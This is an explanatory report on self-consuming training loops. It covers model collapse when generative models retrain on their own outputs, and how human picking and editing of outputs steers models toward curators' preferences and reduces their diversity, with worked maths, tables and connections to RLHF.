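# Self-consuming training loops with human selection and editing of model outputs

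## The retraining loop and what happens without human curation

A self-consuming training loop is the repeated training of a generative model on data that earlier versions of it produced. A generative model estimates a probability distribution from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and then draws new examples from that estimate. The outputs of generative models such as chatbots and image generators end up on the web, where developers collect training data for later models, so a loop can form without anyone planning it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found pictures from several older image generators in LAION-5B, a web-scraped dataset that developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

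People often select or edit model outputs before those outputs go back into training, which is called curation. For example, they post only the picture they like, or fix a draft before publishing it. Theory and simulation broadly agree that over many rounds of curation, the model moves toward what its curators reward and its outputs vary less. Researchers disagree about whether editing an output has a different effect from choosing one, how much fresh human data the loop needs, and whether the modelled loop looks much like the training that companies do.

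### One round, step by step

Midjourney, a commercial service that generates images from written prompts, is the standard example of users selecting model outputs. It returns four images for each prompt, and the user can enlarge a favourite (*Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images*, 2024). *JourneyDB* (2023) is a dataset of 4 million Midjourney images paired with their prompts. It includes only images that users enlarged, according to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024). A model trained on JourneyDB therefore learns only from users' favourites.

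As an example of editing, suppose a company asks annotators to correct a chatbot's draft answers. One annotator fixes a wrong date and cuts a rambling paragraph, and the next version of the chatbot trains on the corrected text.

Both cases fit the same sequence:

1. The current model generates outputs, one or several for each prompt.
2. A curator looks at K of them side by side. K is the choice set size. At Midjourney it is 4; for the annotator with a single draft it is 1.
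3. The curator picks one output and discards the rest, or edits an output by changing its content.
4. The developer mixes the results with fresh human data, meaning data that people made without a model's draft. The fresh share f is the fraction of the mix that is fresh, and the curated share is 1 − f.
5. The developer trains the next model on the mix, and that model starts the next round.

Selecting outputs only changes how often the model's own outputs appear in the training data, while editing them can add something the model would never have generated.

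Step 5 needs a rule for fitting a model to data. Most of the theory assumes maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the training examples jointly most probable. In practice, this means maximising the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each example. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that large language models also learn this way, using the probability they assign to each next word.

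With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood reproduces the training distribution exactly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a model falls short of this. For data with distribution p and a model with distribution q, it is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over examples x from the data, measured in nats, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. If the data are half cats and half dogs and the model generates 90% cats and 10% dogs, the divergence is about 0.51 nats (own arithmetic, for illustration). If the model stops generating dogs, the divergence is infinite.

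### How a curator picks

A theory of picking has to put a number on taste. That number is the reward r(x), which stands for how much curators like output x. To turn rewards into choices, Ferbach and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952. Faced with two outputs, the curator picks the first with probability

exp(r(x₁)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + exp(r(x₂))].

For K outputs, the numerator stays the same and the denominator sums over all K. If four pictures have rewards 1, 0, 0 and −1, their exponentials are 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 5.09. The user then picks the best picture 53% of the time, each of the middle two 20%, and the worst 7% (own arithmetic), so the curator in this model is noisy. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 5 to every reward would not change these probabilities.

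Ferbach and colleagues then write the whole round as a single formula. The next model is the distribution p that maximises

f × (average of ln p(x) over fresh data) + (1 − f) × (average of ln p(x) over curated outputs).

The symbol λ, which Ferbach and colleagues use in place of f, changes meaning from paper to paper. They define it as the ratio of curated to fresh data, so the curated share is λ/(1 + λ) and the fresh share is f = 1/(1 + λ). A λ of 1 means equal amounts of each, a λ of 4 means f = 0.2, and an infinite λ means no fresh data. Xie and Hu use λ for the synthetic share itself, which makes f = 1 − λ. Where a paper writes η for the curated share, f = 1 − η. The λ in Alemohammad and colleagues' work cannot be converted to f, because it measures how closely the sampler sticks to the model's most typical outputs.

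Some of Ferbach and colleagues' results allow the "reference" data to come from the first model instead of from people. In those results, f measures how strongly the loop is tied to its starting point, which is a weaker condition than having a supply of human work.

### Why rare outputs disappear

When K = 1 and editing is forbidden, the curator accepts every output, so the loop has no curation. If f = 0 as well, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Researchers studied this case first. If every round had infinite data and a perfect fit, each model would exactly copy the one before it. All the damage therefore comes from finite data and imperfect fitting.

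The simplest source of error is finite sampling. An output with probability 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples (own arithmetic). If it doesn't appear, maximum likelihood on a plain table of frequencies gives it probability zero, and no later round can bring it back. A rare output can also appear too often by luck, but a later round can undo that error.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) work out the long-run result of this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. An output with initial probability q eventually vanishes with probability 1 − q, and the model ends up generating a single output forever. They call this process model collapse. The model first loses the tails of the distribution, meaning its improbable outputs (early collapse). Later, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often have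 far less variance (late collapse).

This drift has no preferred direction. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyzes the two-outcome case, a biased coin whose probability of heads is re-estimated each round from n tosses of the previous estimate. If that probability starts at 20%, the loop ends at no heads in 80% of runs and at all heads in the other 20%. Averaged over many runs, the share of heads stays at 20% throughout. Human selection adds a direction by pushing the model toward whatever the curators reward.

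Rarer outputs tend to disappear sooner. Suresh and colleagues show that a word's survival time grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original text. By their bound, which their simulations matched closely, a word that occurred once has at least a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, and a word that occurred twenty times has at least a 97% chance (calculated for this report from their formula).

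### The Gaussian case

For continuous data, the standard toy example is a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Each round draws n samples from the current model, computes their mean and variance, and uses the normal distribution with those values as the next model.

Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the n samples from their own mean. The samples are slightly closer to that mean than to the true mean, so the estimate is on average (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. The loss in one round is small, but it compounds, and after k rounds the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^k times the original. With n = 100, it halves in about 69 rounds, because 0.99^69 ≈ 0.50 (own arithmetic).

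Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, so the expected variance stays constant. But the variance still goes to zero in practically every run, as Alemohammad and colleagues and Shumailov and colleagues both prove. Errors multiply from round to round, so even errors that balance on average shrink the variance. For example, a 10% overestimate followed by a 10% underestimate leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of it. For n = 100, a typical run loses half its variance in about 68 rounds (own arithmetic), while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average constant.

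Those rare runs also help explain a more alarming result from Shumailov and colleagues, who prove that the expected squared distance between the fitted distribution and the original grows without limit. Suresh and colleagues show that in any single run the mean wanders before settling at a finite value. These results are compatible because the rare runs make the expectation grow, while a typical run ends as a narrow spike a finite distance from where it began.

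The time to collapse scales about linearly with n, the number of samples per round. Suresh and colleagues prove that if the spread starts at σ₀, the probability that it still exceeds a threshold ε after k rounds is at most (σ₀/ε) × exp(−k/(4n − 1)). With a million samples per round, the expected variance under maximum likelihood would take about 693,000 rounds to halve (own arithmetic). They conclude that forgetting by this route is slow when samples are plentiful and the fit is close to optimal, at least for distributions this simple.

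### Fitting errors, and the first experiments

So if real loops degrade within a handful of rounds, the finite-sample error seen in the simple Gaussian case is probably not the main cause. Shumailov and colleagues name two further sources of error. The first is limited expressivity, meaning that a model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. On its own, this does its harm in the first round, because later models can represent a single bell curve perfectly. The second is the training procedure, including biases in the optimisation method, which would leave errors even with infinite data and an expressive model. Each new model then learns its predecessor's errors and adds its own.

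In language models, the way text is generated adds another distortion. Programs that generate text seldom sample directly from the model's probabilities, and many search for high-probability sequences instead. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that even a perfect model would then over-represent common text in its output, and the next model would train on that skewed output.

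Shumailov and colleagues released their work as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in July 2024. Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a body of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, then had it continue each block of 64 tokens (words or word pieces) with 64 more. These continuations formed an artificial dataset of the same size for the next model. They measured performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens over which a model's prediction is spread, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text lowered it from 115 to 34.

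Models trained on generated text with no original data in later rounds degraded, though they still learned part of the task. When a random 10% of the original data was kept in every round, they degraded only slightly. More of the generated text consisted of sequences that the first model considered probable, but there was also a growing tail of text that the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Because such repetition was a possible cause of the degradation, the researchers penalised repeated phrases, but perplexity doubled compared with training without the penalty.

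The experiment is good evidence that errors compound through fine-tuning, but weaker evidence of how fast they do. The team generated text by beam search, keeping the five most probable partial continuations at each step, which trims rare text before any retraining. The model was also tiny by current standards.

In a paper first posted as a preprint in July 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues worked mainly with images and trained each generation of models from scratch. They called the resulting decline Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease. They compared a loop that used only synthetic data with one that added the same real data every round and one that added new real data every round. They measured quality by precision (the share of generated images that could plausibly be real), diversity by recall (how much of the variety in the real images the model covers), and overall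 distance from the real data by the FID score.

In the purely synthetic loop, a StyleGAN2 face generator that began with 70,000 photographs lost both precision and recall within five generations. A faint cross-hatching on the faces grew stronger with each generation. The researchers suspect that this pattern comes from the network's architecture. If so, it is a fitting error that more samples would not have removed. They attribute the general drift to finite data. Both explanations could be right, because an image generator must estimate far more than a mean and a variance, so 70,000 examples do not limit its drift as well as they would limit a Gaussian's.

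Adding the fixed set of real photographs slowed the decline but didn't stop it, even though that experiment also kept a growing pool of synthetic images from earlier generations. Quality and diversity held up when each round included enough newly collected real data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes later work on a milder remedy, which keeps part of the human data alongside the generated data.

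The most useful result from Alemohammad and colleagues for loops that involve people concerns sampling bias, λ, which is unrelated to f. Developers and users rarely keep a random sample of outputs. They pick the ones they like by hand, or they use a setting that keeps the generator close to its most typical images. When Alemohammad and colleagues used such a setting, precision rose and recall fell faster than before. Handwritten digits that became illegible by the tenth generation under unbiased sampling stayed legible under biased sampling, but they converged toward a single version of each digit.

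In the Gaussian case, selection can narrow a model far faster than random sampling error does. If biased sampling cuts the variance to 80% of its previous value in each round, about 11% of the original variance remains after ten rounds, compared with about 90% after ten rounds of refitting without that bias at n = 100 (own arithmetic).

The dial is an imperfect stand-in for a human curator because it always favours what the model already generates most. A curator may love an output that the model produces once in ten thousand tries, and a reward that is separate from the model's own probabilities can represent that preference.

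## The case that picking teaches the model what curators prefer

Ferbach and colleagues analyse loops in which a reward of this kind determines which outputs reach the next model. Their central result covers a loop with no fresh data (f = 0), in which a curator picks one output from each set of K and the developer trains only on the winners. The average reward rises every round, and in the limit the model generates only the outputs that curators like best. The training data contain no scores or losing outputs, but the next model still learns the curators' preferences because it imitates the winners, among which favoured outputs are already more common.

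### How one round of picking changes the model

Take one particular output x and ask how often it appears among the winners. The current model has to generate it, and it then has to win against K − 1 rivals from the same model. Write w(x) for exp(r(x)), the weight of x in the picking rule, so that x wins with probability w(x) divided by the total weight of the K candidates. Averaging this over all the rivals that the model might generate gives the average win rate of x. Since x could occupy any of the K places in the set, its probability among the winners is its probability under the current model, times K, times its average win rate. With a perfect fit, the same expression describes the next model:

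pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × H(x), with H(x) = K × (average win rate of x).

pₜ is the model after t rounds, and p₀ is the first model. Each contest has one winner, so the win rate averaged over all outputs is 1/K, and H(x) is x's win rate divided by that average. If H(x) is 1.5, x wins 50% more often than average and its probability rises by half.

H can never exceed K, because an output can at most win every comparison. With two candidates, an output's probability can at most double in a round, and with Midjourney's four it can at most quadruple. Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K as a form of regularisation, meaning that it limits how far one round can push the model toward high-reward outputs. H also depends on the other candidates. As the model improves, the same picture is compared with better ones and wins less often.

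The formula becomes simpler when K is large. The rivals' weights then add up to roughly K times the model's average weight, and the contribution of x to the total becomes negligible. H(x) approaches

w(x) / (average of w over the current model's outputs).

So each round multiplies the probability of every output by exp(r(x)), then divides by a common factor so that the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the current model as the prior and exp(r(x)) as the likelihood. No curator could compare thousands of pictures at once, but this limit is easy to solve over many rounds and shows the strongest effect this kind of picking can have.

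### An example with two types of output

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are of a type that curators prefer, and each of these is twice as likely to be picked as an ordinary output in the same set. The preferred type then has a weight of 2 and the ordinary type a weight of 1, a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. For large K, the odds of the preferred type double every round. They start at 1 to 9, and after ten rounds they are 1,024 to 9, or about 114 to 1.

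When curators choose between two outputs (K = 2), a preferred output beats an ordinary one two times in three and beats another preferred output half the time. If the preferred share is s, the next round's share is s + s(1 − s)/3. The table shows this report's own calculations of the preferred share, round by round, for three choice set sizes.

| Round | K = 2 | K = 4 | Large K |
|---|---|---|---|
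| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| 3 | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| 5 | 34% | 57% | 78% |
| 7 | 49% | 79% | 93% |
| 10 | 73% | 95% | 99% |

The preferred share reaches nearly 100% in every column, and K only affects how long that takes. The share passes 99% after ten rounds for large K, thirteen for K = 4 and twenty for K = 2. Going from two candidates to four closes most of the gap to the large-K limit, so the limit is a reasonable approximation for an interface like Midjourney's.

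A mild preference can also make a rare type of output common. If the preferred type starts at one in ten thousand outputs, large-K picking makes it the majority after fourteen rounds (own arithmetic).

### Why the average reward keeps rising

The first general result of Ferbach and colleagues, their Lemma 2.2, says that the average weight rises each round by at least a fixed multiple of its variance:

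(average of w after the round) ≥ (average of w before) + [(K − 1)/K] × (variance of w before) / w_max.

Here w_max is the highest weight that the first model's outputs can have. The lemma is about exp(r), but the average of r also rises because H is larger for outputs with a higher reward.

The proof starts from a single set of candidates. The curator picks candidate i with probability wᵢ divided by the sum of the weights, so the expected weight of the pick is the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of the weights. Subtract the plain average of the set, and some algebra leaves

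(sum of (wᵢ − wⱼ)² over all pairs) / (K × sum of the weights).

This is a sum of squares divided by a positive number, so on average a pick is at least as good as a random draw from the same set, and strictly better unless all the candidates have equal weight. The four pictures from the earlier example, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and −1, have an average weight of 1.27, and the expected weight of the pick is 1.87 (own arithmetic).

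To get from one set to the whole model, average over all the sets that the model might generate. The expected squared difference between two random outputs is twice the variance, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the sum of the weights can't exceed K × w_max. Putting these together gives the lemma. (The published proof prints some of the inequality signs in this step the wrong way round, but the argument holds.)

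In the two-type example with K = 2, the lemma guarantees that the preferred share rises from 10% to at least 12.25% in the first round. The actual share, by my own arithmetic, is 13%.

The average weight can never exceed w_max, so its total gain over all rounds is finite. Each round's gain is at least a fixed multiple of the variance of the weight in that round, so the variances also have a finite sum and must shrink toward zero. They don't have to shrink every round, though. In the example, the variance is s(1 − s), which climbs from 0.09 to 0.25 as the two types approach equal shares and then falls. After ten rounds of large-K picking, it is below 0.01 (own arithmetic).

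Vanishing variance alone would allow the loop to get stuck with every output equally mediocre. Ferbach and colleagues rule this out by showing that the share of outputs above any given reward never falls. In every contest, the candidates above that reward have a higher average weight than those below it, so as a group they win at least their proportional share. If the first model generates some outputs close to the top reward, every later model will generate at least as large a share of them. As long as the average weight stays well below w_max, those outputs keep the variance above some minimum, so by the lemma the average must rise again. The average weight therefore climbs to w_max.

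### Where the loop ends

An equilibrium of this loop is a model that another round of picking leaves unchanged. Ferbach and colleagues show that, for K of 2 or more, a model is an equilibrium exactly when all its outputs have the same reward. If two kinds of output differ in reward, picking makes the better one more common relative to the other. The distribution of the original human data is therefore not an equilibrium, unless curators like everything in it equally. But a model whose outputs are all equally bad would not change, because the curator has nothing better to pick.

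Theorem 2.1 shows that if the first model has a positive probability of generating an output with the top reward, the models converge to the first model restricted to its top-reward outputs, with the probabilities scaled up to add to one. Convergence here means that the KL divergence from this limit to the current model goes to zero. That divergence equals −ln(share of outputs with the top reward), so it goes to zero exactly when this share approaches 100%. In the two-type example, the divergence starts at 2.30 nats. After ten rounds it is 0.31 nats for K = 2 and about 0.01 nats for large K (own arithmetic).

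Because H depends on x only through its reward, picking never changes the relative proportions of outputs with equal reward. If the first model generates three top-reward castles for every top-reward bridge, the limit keeps that three-to-one ratio. So the variance of the reward vanishes, and how much variety survives depends on how many kinds of output tie for the highest reward.

"Top" means the best output the first model could already produce. Because H multiplies existing probabilities, an output that the first model generates with probability zero stays at zero, however much curators would like it. In this sense, picking teaches the model which of its own outputs to prefer.

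The theorem requires the top reward to have positive probability at the start, which can fail for continuous data such as images. For example, the reward might rise steadily toward one perfect picture, which the first model generates with probability zero even though it generates pictures arbitrarily close to it. Lemma 2.2 still applies, so the average weight approaches its maximum. But the model concentrates on an ever smaller region around the perfect picture and does not converge to any distribution with a density.

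### What the proof assumes

The reward must have a finite upper limit over the first model's outputs. Ferbach and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for images, since pixel values lie in a fixed range and any continuous reward over images with such values has a maximum.

Without the upper limit on the reward, the reward still rises, but its variance no longer has to vanish. For example, if the outputs are numbers from a standard normal distribution and the reward is the number itself, multiplying the bell curve by exp(x) and renormalising shifts it one unit to the right without changing its shape. Under large-K picking, this model moves up by one unit per round forever and never narrows (own arithmetic).

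The more demanding assumption is that each new model fits the picked outputs perfectly. This requires unlimited data, unlimited model capacity and a training procedure that always finds the best fit. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, make a similar assumption and warn that it may fail in practice because of noisy optimisation, local optima and limited training budgets.

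Perfect fitting removes every source of error that drives the uncurated loop to collapse. The theorem therefore describes the effect of picking alone, not whether that effect outweighs sampling error. For a rare output, sampling error may well have the larger effect. If the developer keeps 2,500 picks per round, the preferred type that starts at one in ten thousand has about a 61% chance of being absent from the first round's picks, even with large K (own arithmetic). A model that is a plain table of frequencies could then never generate it again, although a neural network might still generate something similar.

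The proof also assumes that every curator has the same reward function in every round. Its formulas don't include the prompt. The natural way to apply them to a model that responds to prompts is to treat each prompt separately, so the model would settle on the best-liked castles for one prompt and the best-liked dogs for another.

### The link to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for fitting a model to people's preferences. Developers first collect comparisons between outputs and fit a reward model, a program that estimates r(x). They then adjust the generative model to maximise

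(average reward of q) − β × (KL divergence of q from the starting model),

where q is the model under adjustment. The number β sets how much the developers charge for moving away from the starting model, which they do partly to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward estimate.

The exact solution to this problem is a target distribution proportional to p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β), where p₀ is the starting model. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of q from the target, so it is highest when q equals the target.

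When K is large, each round of picking multiplies the probability of an output x by a factor proportional to exp(r(x)), so after t rounds the model is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x)). This matches the RLHF formula when β = 1/t. One round of picking is therefore equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty of 1, and ten rounds to a penalty of 0.1. For two outputs whose rewards differ by one unit, one round multiplies the odds by 2.7 and ten rounds multiply them by about 22,000 (own arithmetic).

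Ferbach and colleagues call this connection surprising, because imitating a filtered dataset seems different from maximising a reward. RLHF requires an explicit estimate of the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative that skips the reward model, still requires a record of which output lost each comparison. A dataset like JourneyDB has neither, but it can still convey the preference because the losers came from the current model, whose distribution serves as the baseline. For large K, ln(pₜ₊₁(x)/pₜ(x)) equals r(x) plus a constant, so one could in principle recover the reward by comparing two successive models.

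In RLHF, developers choose the penalty weight β, so they can keep the model as close to its starting point as they like. In the picking loop, the equivalent weight falls every round without anyone choosing it. If the loop continues forever, the weight approaches zero, leaving only reward maximisation, and the model approaches the end point in Theorem 2.1. Someone who just retrains on popular outputs may therefore be doing increasingly aggressive preference training without intending to.

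The match with β = 1/t is exact only in the large-K limit. Smaller choice sets move the model more slowly, as the table shows. Ten rounds of pairwise picking move the two-type model about as far as 4.6 rounds of large-K picking, so the equivalent penalty is about 0.22 instead of 0.1 (own arithmetic). For K = 2, the loop may more closely resemble DPO. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) note in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that both use the Bradley–Terry model of paired choices. They describe the loop's effect on the model's distribution as similar to DPO's, but don't claim that the training procedure is the same.

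### Simulations with simple shapes and aeroplanes

Ferbach and colleagues first tested the theory on points in a plane. In each round they generated 10,000 points, compared them in pairs, kept 5,000 winners and trained a new diffusion model from scratch. A diffusion model generates data by gradually removing noise. Retraining every round was practical because the networks were tiny and trained in minutes.

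One dataset was a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters. The reward was highest, and equal, for all points within distance 1 of one cluster's centre, and it fell steeply outside that disc. A point half a unit outside the disc would be picked over a point inside it less than 1% of the time (own arithmetic). The reward was deliberately flat inside the disc to stop the loop from shrinking to a single point. Theorem 2.1 predicts that the model will keep the part of the original distribution inside the disc. Over eight iterations, the model's output did concentrate on the favoured cluster and disappear from the other seven.

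The second dataset, two moons, consists of two interlocking crescents. The reward was a multiple of the probability that a small classifier, trained to tell the crescents apart, assigned to one chosen crescent. The model ended up generating only that crescent.

The experiment with images used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Ferbach and colleagues started from a generator trained on its 50,000 training images. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. The curator was a pretrained image classifier with 92.4% accuracy, and the reward was five times the probability it assigned to "aeroplane". An image with an aeroplane probability of 1 would win 99.3% of paired contests against an image with a probability of 0 (own arithmetic). This preference was far stronger than the one in the two-type example.

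The aeroplane class came to dominate, and the average reward rose in every round. The images became more uniform but no less realistic, and their precision rose. Their FID score got much worse, but the researchers attribute most of that to the lopsided class proportions.

These experiments are a useful check on the assumption of perfect fitting, because the CIFAR-10 model was a real neural network with limited training. Training it from scratch would have taken about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so the researchers only fine-tuned it in each round. The loop still behaved as the theorem predicts.

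The experiments are a weaker check on the rest of the theory. The picks followed the theory's own choice rule with a fixed reward, so the experiments can't show whether people pick this way. They also don't test the predicted speed on images, because the paper doesn't state K for the CIFAR-10 runs. The paper plots only one aeroplane run, although three repeats of a related CIFAR-10 experiment gave similar curves.

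### What later work confirms

Wei and Zhang repeated the image experiment as a baseline for a study of malicious curators. They used a diffusion model and a graded reward for the CIFAR-10 classes, from 10 for aeroplanes and 9 for automobiles down to 1 for trucks. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 25,000. With honest curation, the aeroplane share grew, the average reward rose steadily and image quality did not noticeably decline. They describe this result as consistent with the earlier findings. A run on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, also shifted toward the preferred classes.

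One of their figures allows a rough check on how fast the model moves toward the curators' preferences. After one round of honest curation on CIFAR-10, the average reward was 6.36. Equal shares of all ten classes would average 5.5, and exact fitting to pairwise picks would raise that to about 7.0 (own arithmetic). If the curation was pairwise and the first model generated the classes about equally, the average reward rose by only a little over half the amount the formula predicts. Imperfect training or the learned reward model used for the picking could explain the gap.

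Zhao and colleagues re-derived the update and the convergence theorem for curators whose rewards vary randomly between people and over time. The Bradley–Terry curator in the earlier theory already makes noisy choices, although the paper describes it as always picking the best output. Their model adds random variation to the reward itself. If this variation follows the same distribution for every output, the loop still converges on the same outputs. When the variation is zero, their limit is the one in Theorem 2.1.

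They also give a sharper guarantee for large K, that the gain per round is at least the variance of the weight divided by its current average. The original lemma divides by the maximum, which is larger. In the two-type example, the sharper bound is 8.2 percentage points, exactly the first-round rise from 10% to 18.2%, while the original lemma guarantees only 4.5 points (own arithmetic).

Another of their results complicates the idea that the loop learns what curators prefer. Without fresh or reference data, the loop's limit is unstable, meaning that a small change in the reward can change it completely. If two types of output start at 50% each and curators like them equally, picking leaves them at 50% each. If the reward of one type is higher by just 0.01, that type eventually takes over entirely. But under large-K picking, its share is only 52.5% after ten rounds, and it needs about 460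 rounds to reach 99% (own arithmetic). The limit therefore exaggerates tiny preferences in a way that a loop of realistic length would not.

Two papers from 2026 accept the result for a single model with fixed preferences but study other settings. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) considers several models that train on each other's curated outputs as well as their own. It restates the earlier conclusion that, for an isolated model, more curation consistently improves alignment with human preferences in the long run. With several models, the relationship is no longer monotonic, so more curation can improve alignment up to a point and then reduce it, or the reverse.

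In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model a reward that changes as people come to like what they see often. Training only on picked outputs still makes the loop converge on a single output, but several outcomes are possible. An output with an early advantage can take over because people see it more often and so come to like it more. The final model then reflects tastes that the loop helped to form.

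## The case that picking narrows what the model can produce

If picking goes on long enough, the model generates only the outputs that curators like best. Ferbach and colleagues warn that a model trained on a curated web "will lose diversity and collapse to the highest reward samples". Their proof shows less than this suggests, because "collapse" can refer to a fall in either of two quantities, and one can fall without the other.

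### Reward variance and diversity

In the exact theory, only the reward variance has to go to zero. The outputs can still differ from one another, because those that tie for the top reward keep their original proportions relative to one another.

Suppose the first model generates a thousand kinds of picture equally often, and curators like a hundred of them equally and more than the rest. The loop ends with the model producing only those hundred kinds, in equal shares. The chance that two random outputs are of the same kind rises from 0.1% to 1% (own arithmetic). If curators like a single kind best, that chance rises to 100%. The reward variance is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish a fairly varied model from one that produces only a single kind of picture.

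Diversity can also fall while quality holds steady. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) ran a language-model loop on logic expressions because a program can check their correctness unambiguously. The models kept producing correct outputs, but the outputs became less diverse, and the size of the drop depended on the share of generated data.

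### Why ties give little protection

The argument that picking still destroys variety is that exact ties are rare. Ferbach and colleagues had to create a tie in their experiment with eight clusters by making the reward flat inside a disc. How much people like different pictures or paragraphs presumably varies by small degrees, and the loop compounds every difference until only the best-liked kind remains.

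For example, a model might start with a very large number of equally common kinds of output, whose rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The curators' preference is then weak, since they pick a kind one standard deviation above the average only about 10% more often than an average kind. Under large-K picking, the chance that two random outputs are of the same kind grows by a factor of exp(0.01 × t²) after t rounds, which is 2.7 after ten rounds and 9.5 after fifteen (own arithmetic).

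Even exact ties don't last if each round uses a finite number of picks. Picking doesn't hold equally liked outputs at their original shares, so those shares drift by chance, as in a loop without curation. If the developer keeps n picks per round, the chance that two random outputs differ shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round. That chance halves in about 1,700 rounds with 2,500 picks per round, and in about seven rounds with only ten picks for a particular prompt (own arithmetic). The second figure assumes a separate model for each prompt. A neural network shares what it learns across prompts, so it would probably drift more slowly. I therefore put less weight on drift than on the rarity of ties, except for unusual prompts.

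### Two Gaussian examples

A normal distribution shows how fast picking can narrow a model. Suppose the outputs are numbers with variance s₀², and the reward is

r(x) = −(x − c)² / (2v).

Curators like outputs at c best, and v measures their tolerance for outputs away from c. They pick an output at distance √v from c about 61% as often as one at c.

When K is large, each round multiplies the model's density by exp(r(x)) and rescales it. Here exp(r(x)) is itself a bell curve, with centre c and variance v. Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve, and its precision, meaning one divided by its variance, is the sum of their precisions. So each round adds 1/v to the precision, and after t rounds

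1/sₜ² = 1/s₀² + t/v.

If v equals the starting variance s₀², the variance after t rounds is s₀²/(1 + t), which is half the original after one round and a tenth after nine. After t rounds, the mean has moved t/(1 + t) of the way from its starting point to c.

The table compares this with two loops from earlier in the report, one using biased sampling that keeps 80% of the variance each round and one refitting to 100 samples without curation. The figures are the share of the original variance that remains (own arithmetic).

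| Round | Picking with v = s₀² | Biased sampling | Refitting, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | 25% | 51% | 97% |
| 9 | 10% | 13% | 91% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 74% |

Picking narrows the model quickly at first, then more slowly. Once the outputs are all close to c, curators have little reason to prefer one over another, so their choices become nearly random. Biased sampling doesn't slow down, because it always removes the same fraction of the remaining spread.

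The speed of narrowing depends heavily on the curators' tolerance, v. The variance takes v/s₀² rounds to halve, which is one round if v equals the starting variance and ten if v is ten times as large. Pairwise picking (K = 2) is also slower, because when two candidates differ only slightly in reward, it shifts the model about half as far as the large-K formula does (own arithmetic).

This example also shows why reward variance is a poor measure of diversity. If the mean starts at c, the reward variance is s⁴/(2v²), which is proportional to the square of the output variance. After nine rounds, the output variance has fallen by a factor of 10 and the reward variance by a factor of 100 (own arithmetic).

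The second example returns to the linear reward r(x) = x, which moves a standard normal distribution to the right forever without narrowing it. If that reward is capped at 3, every output above 3 gets the same top reward. Theorem 2.1 then applies, and the loop converges to the part of the original bell curve above 3. The range of tied outputs is unlimited, but the variance of the resulting distribution is only about 7% of the original, and 83% of its outputs lie between 3 and 3.5 (own arithmetic). A tie keeps the tied outputs in their original proportions, so it preserves only as much variety as the first model had among its best outputs, and this model generated very few numbers much larger than 3.

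Selection can also widen a distribution if it favours unusual outputs. Shabgahi and colleagues calculate that training only on the samples of a Gaussian at least a standard deviations from its mean multiplies the variance by

1 + a × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a and Φ is the area to the left of a. By this formula, discarding the middle fifth of the samples would roughly cancel the biased sampling in the table (own arithmetic). The correction needs care. In their own simulation, with 10,000 samples per round, one threshold delayed the collapse substantially, while a slightly more aggressive one could make the variance grow without limit. Picking therefore narrows a model when curators agree on a best region and the model can reach it. It doesn't have to narrow a model whose curators prize the unusual, at least until the model reaches the most extreme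 outputs it can generate.

### How picking narrows traits that nobody judges

Rewarding one trait can also narrow another that curators ignore. Suppose the first model produces pictures whose brightness and colour have a correlation of 0.9, and curators reward only a particular brightness. Picking doesn't change how colour depends on brightness, so as brightness converges to one value, most of the variation in colour disappears too. In the Gaussian case, the variance of colour falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19% of its original value (own arithmetic). If the traits were independent, colour would keep all its variance.

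Ferbach and colleagues ran an image experiment with the same structure, using the CIFAR-10 set-up from their aeroplane run, again with no fresh data. They changed the reward to 15 times the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigned to any of the ten classes. A picture that the classifier was certain about would therefore beat one with 90% confidence in about 82% of pairwise contests (own arithmetic). A cat and a truck recognised with equal confidence receive the same reward.

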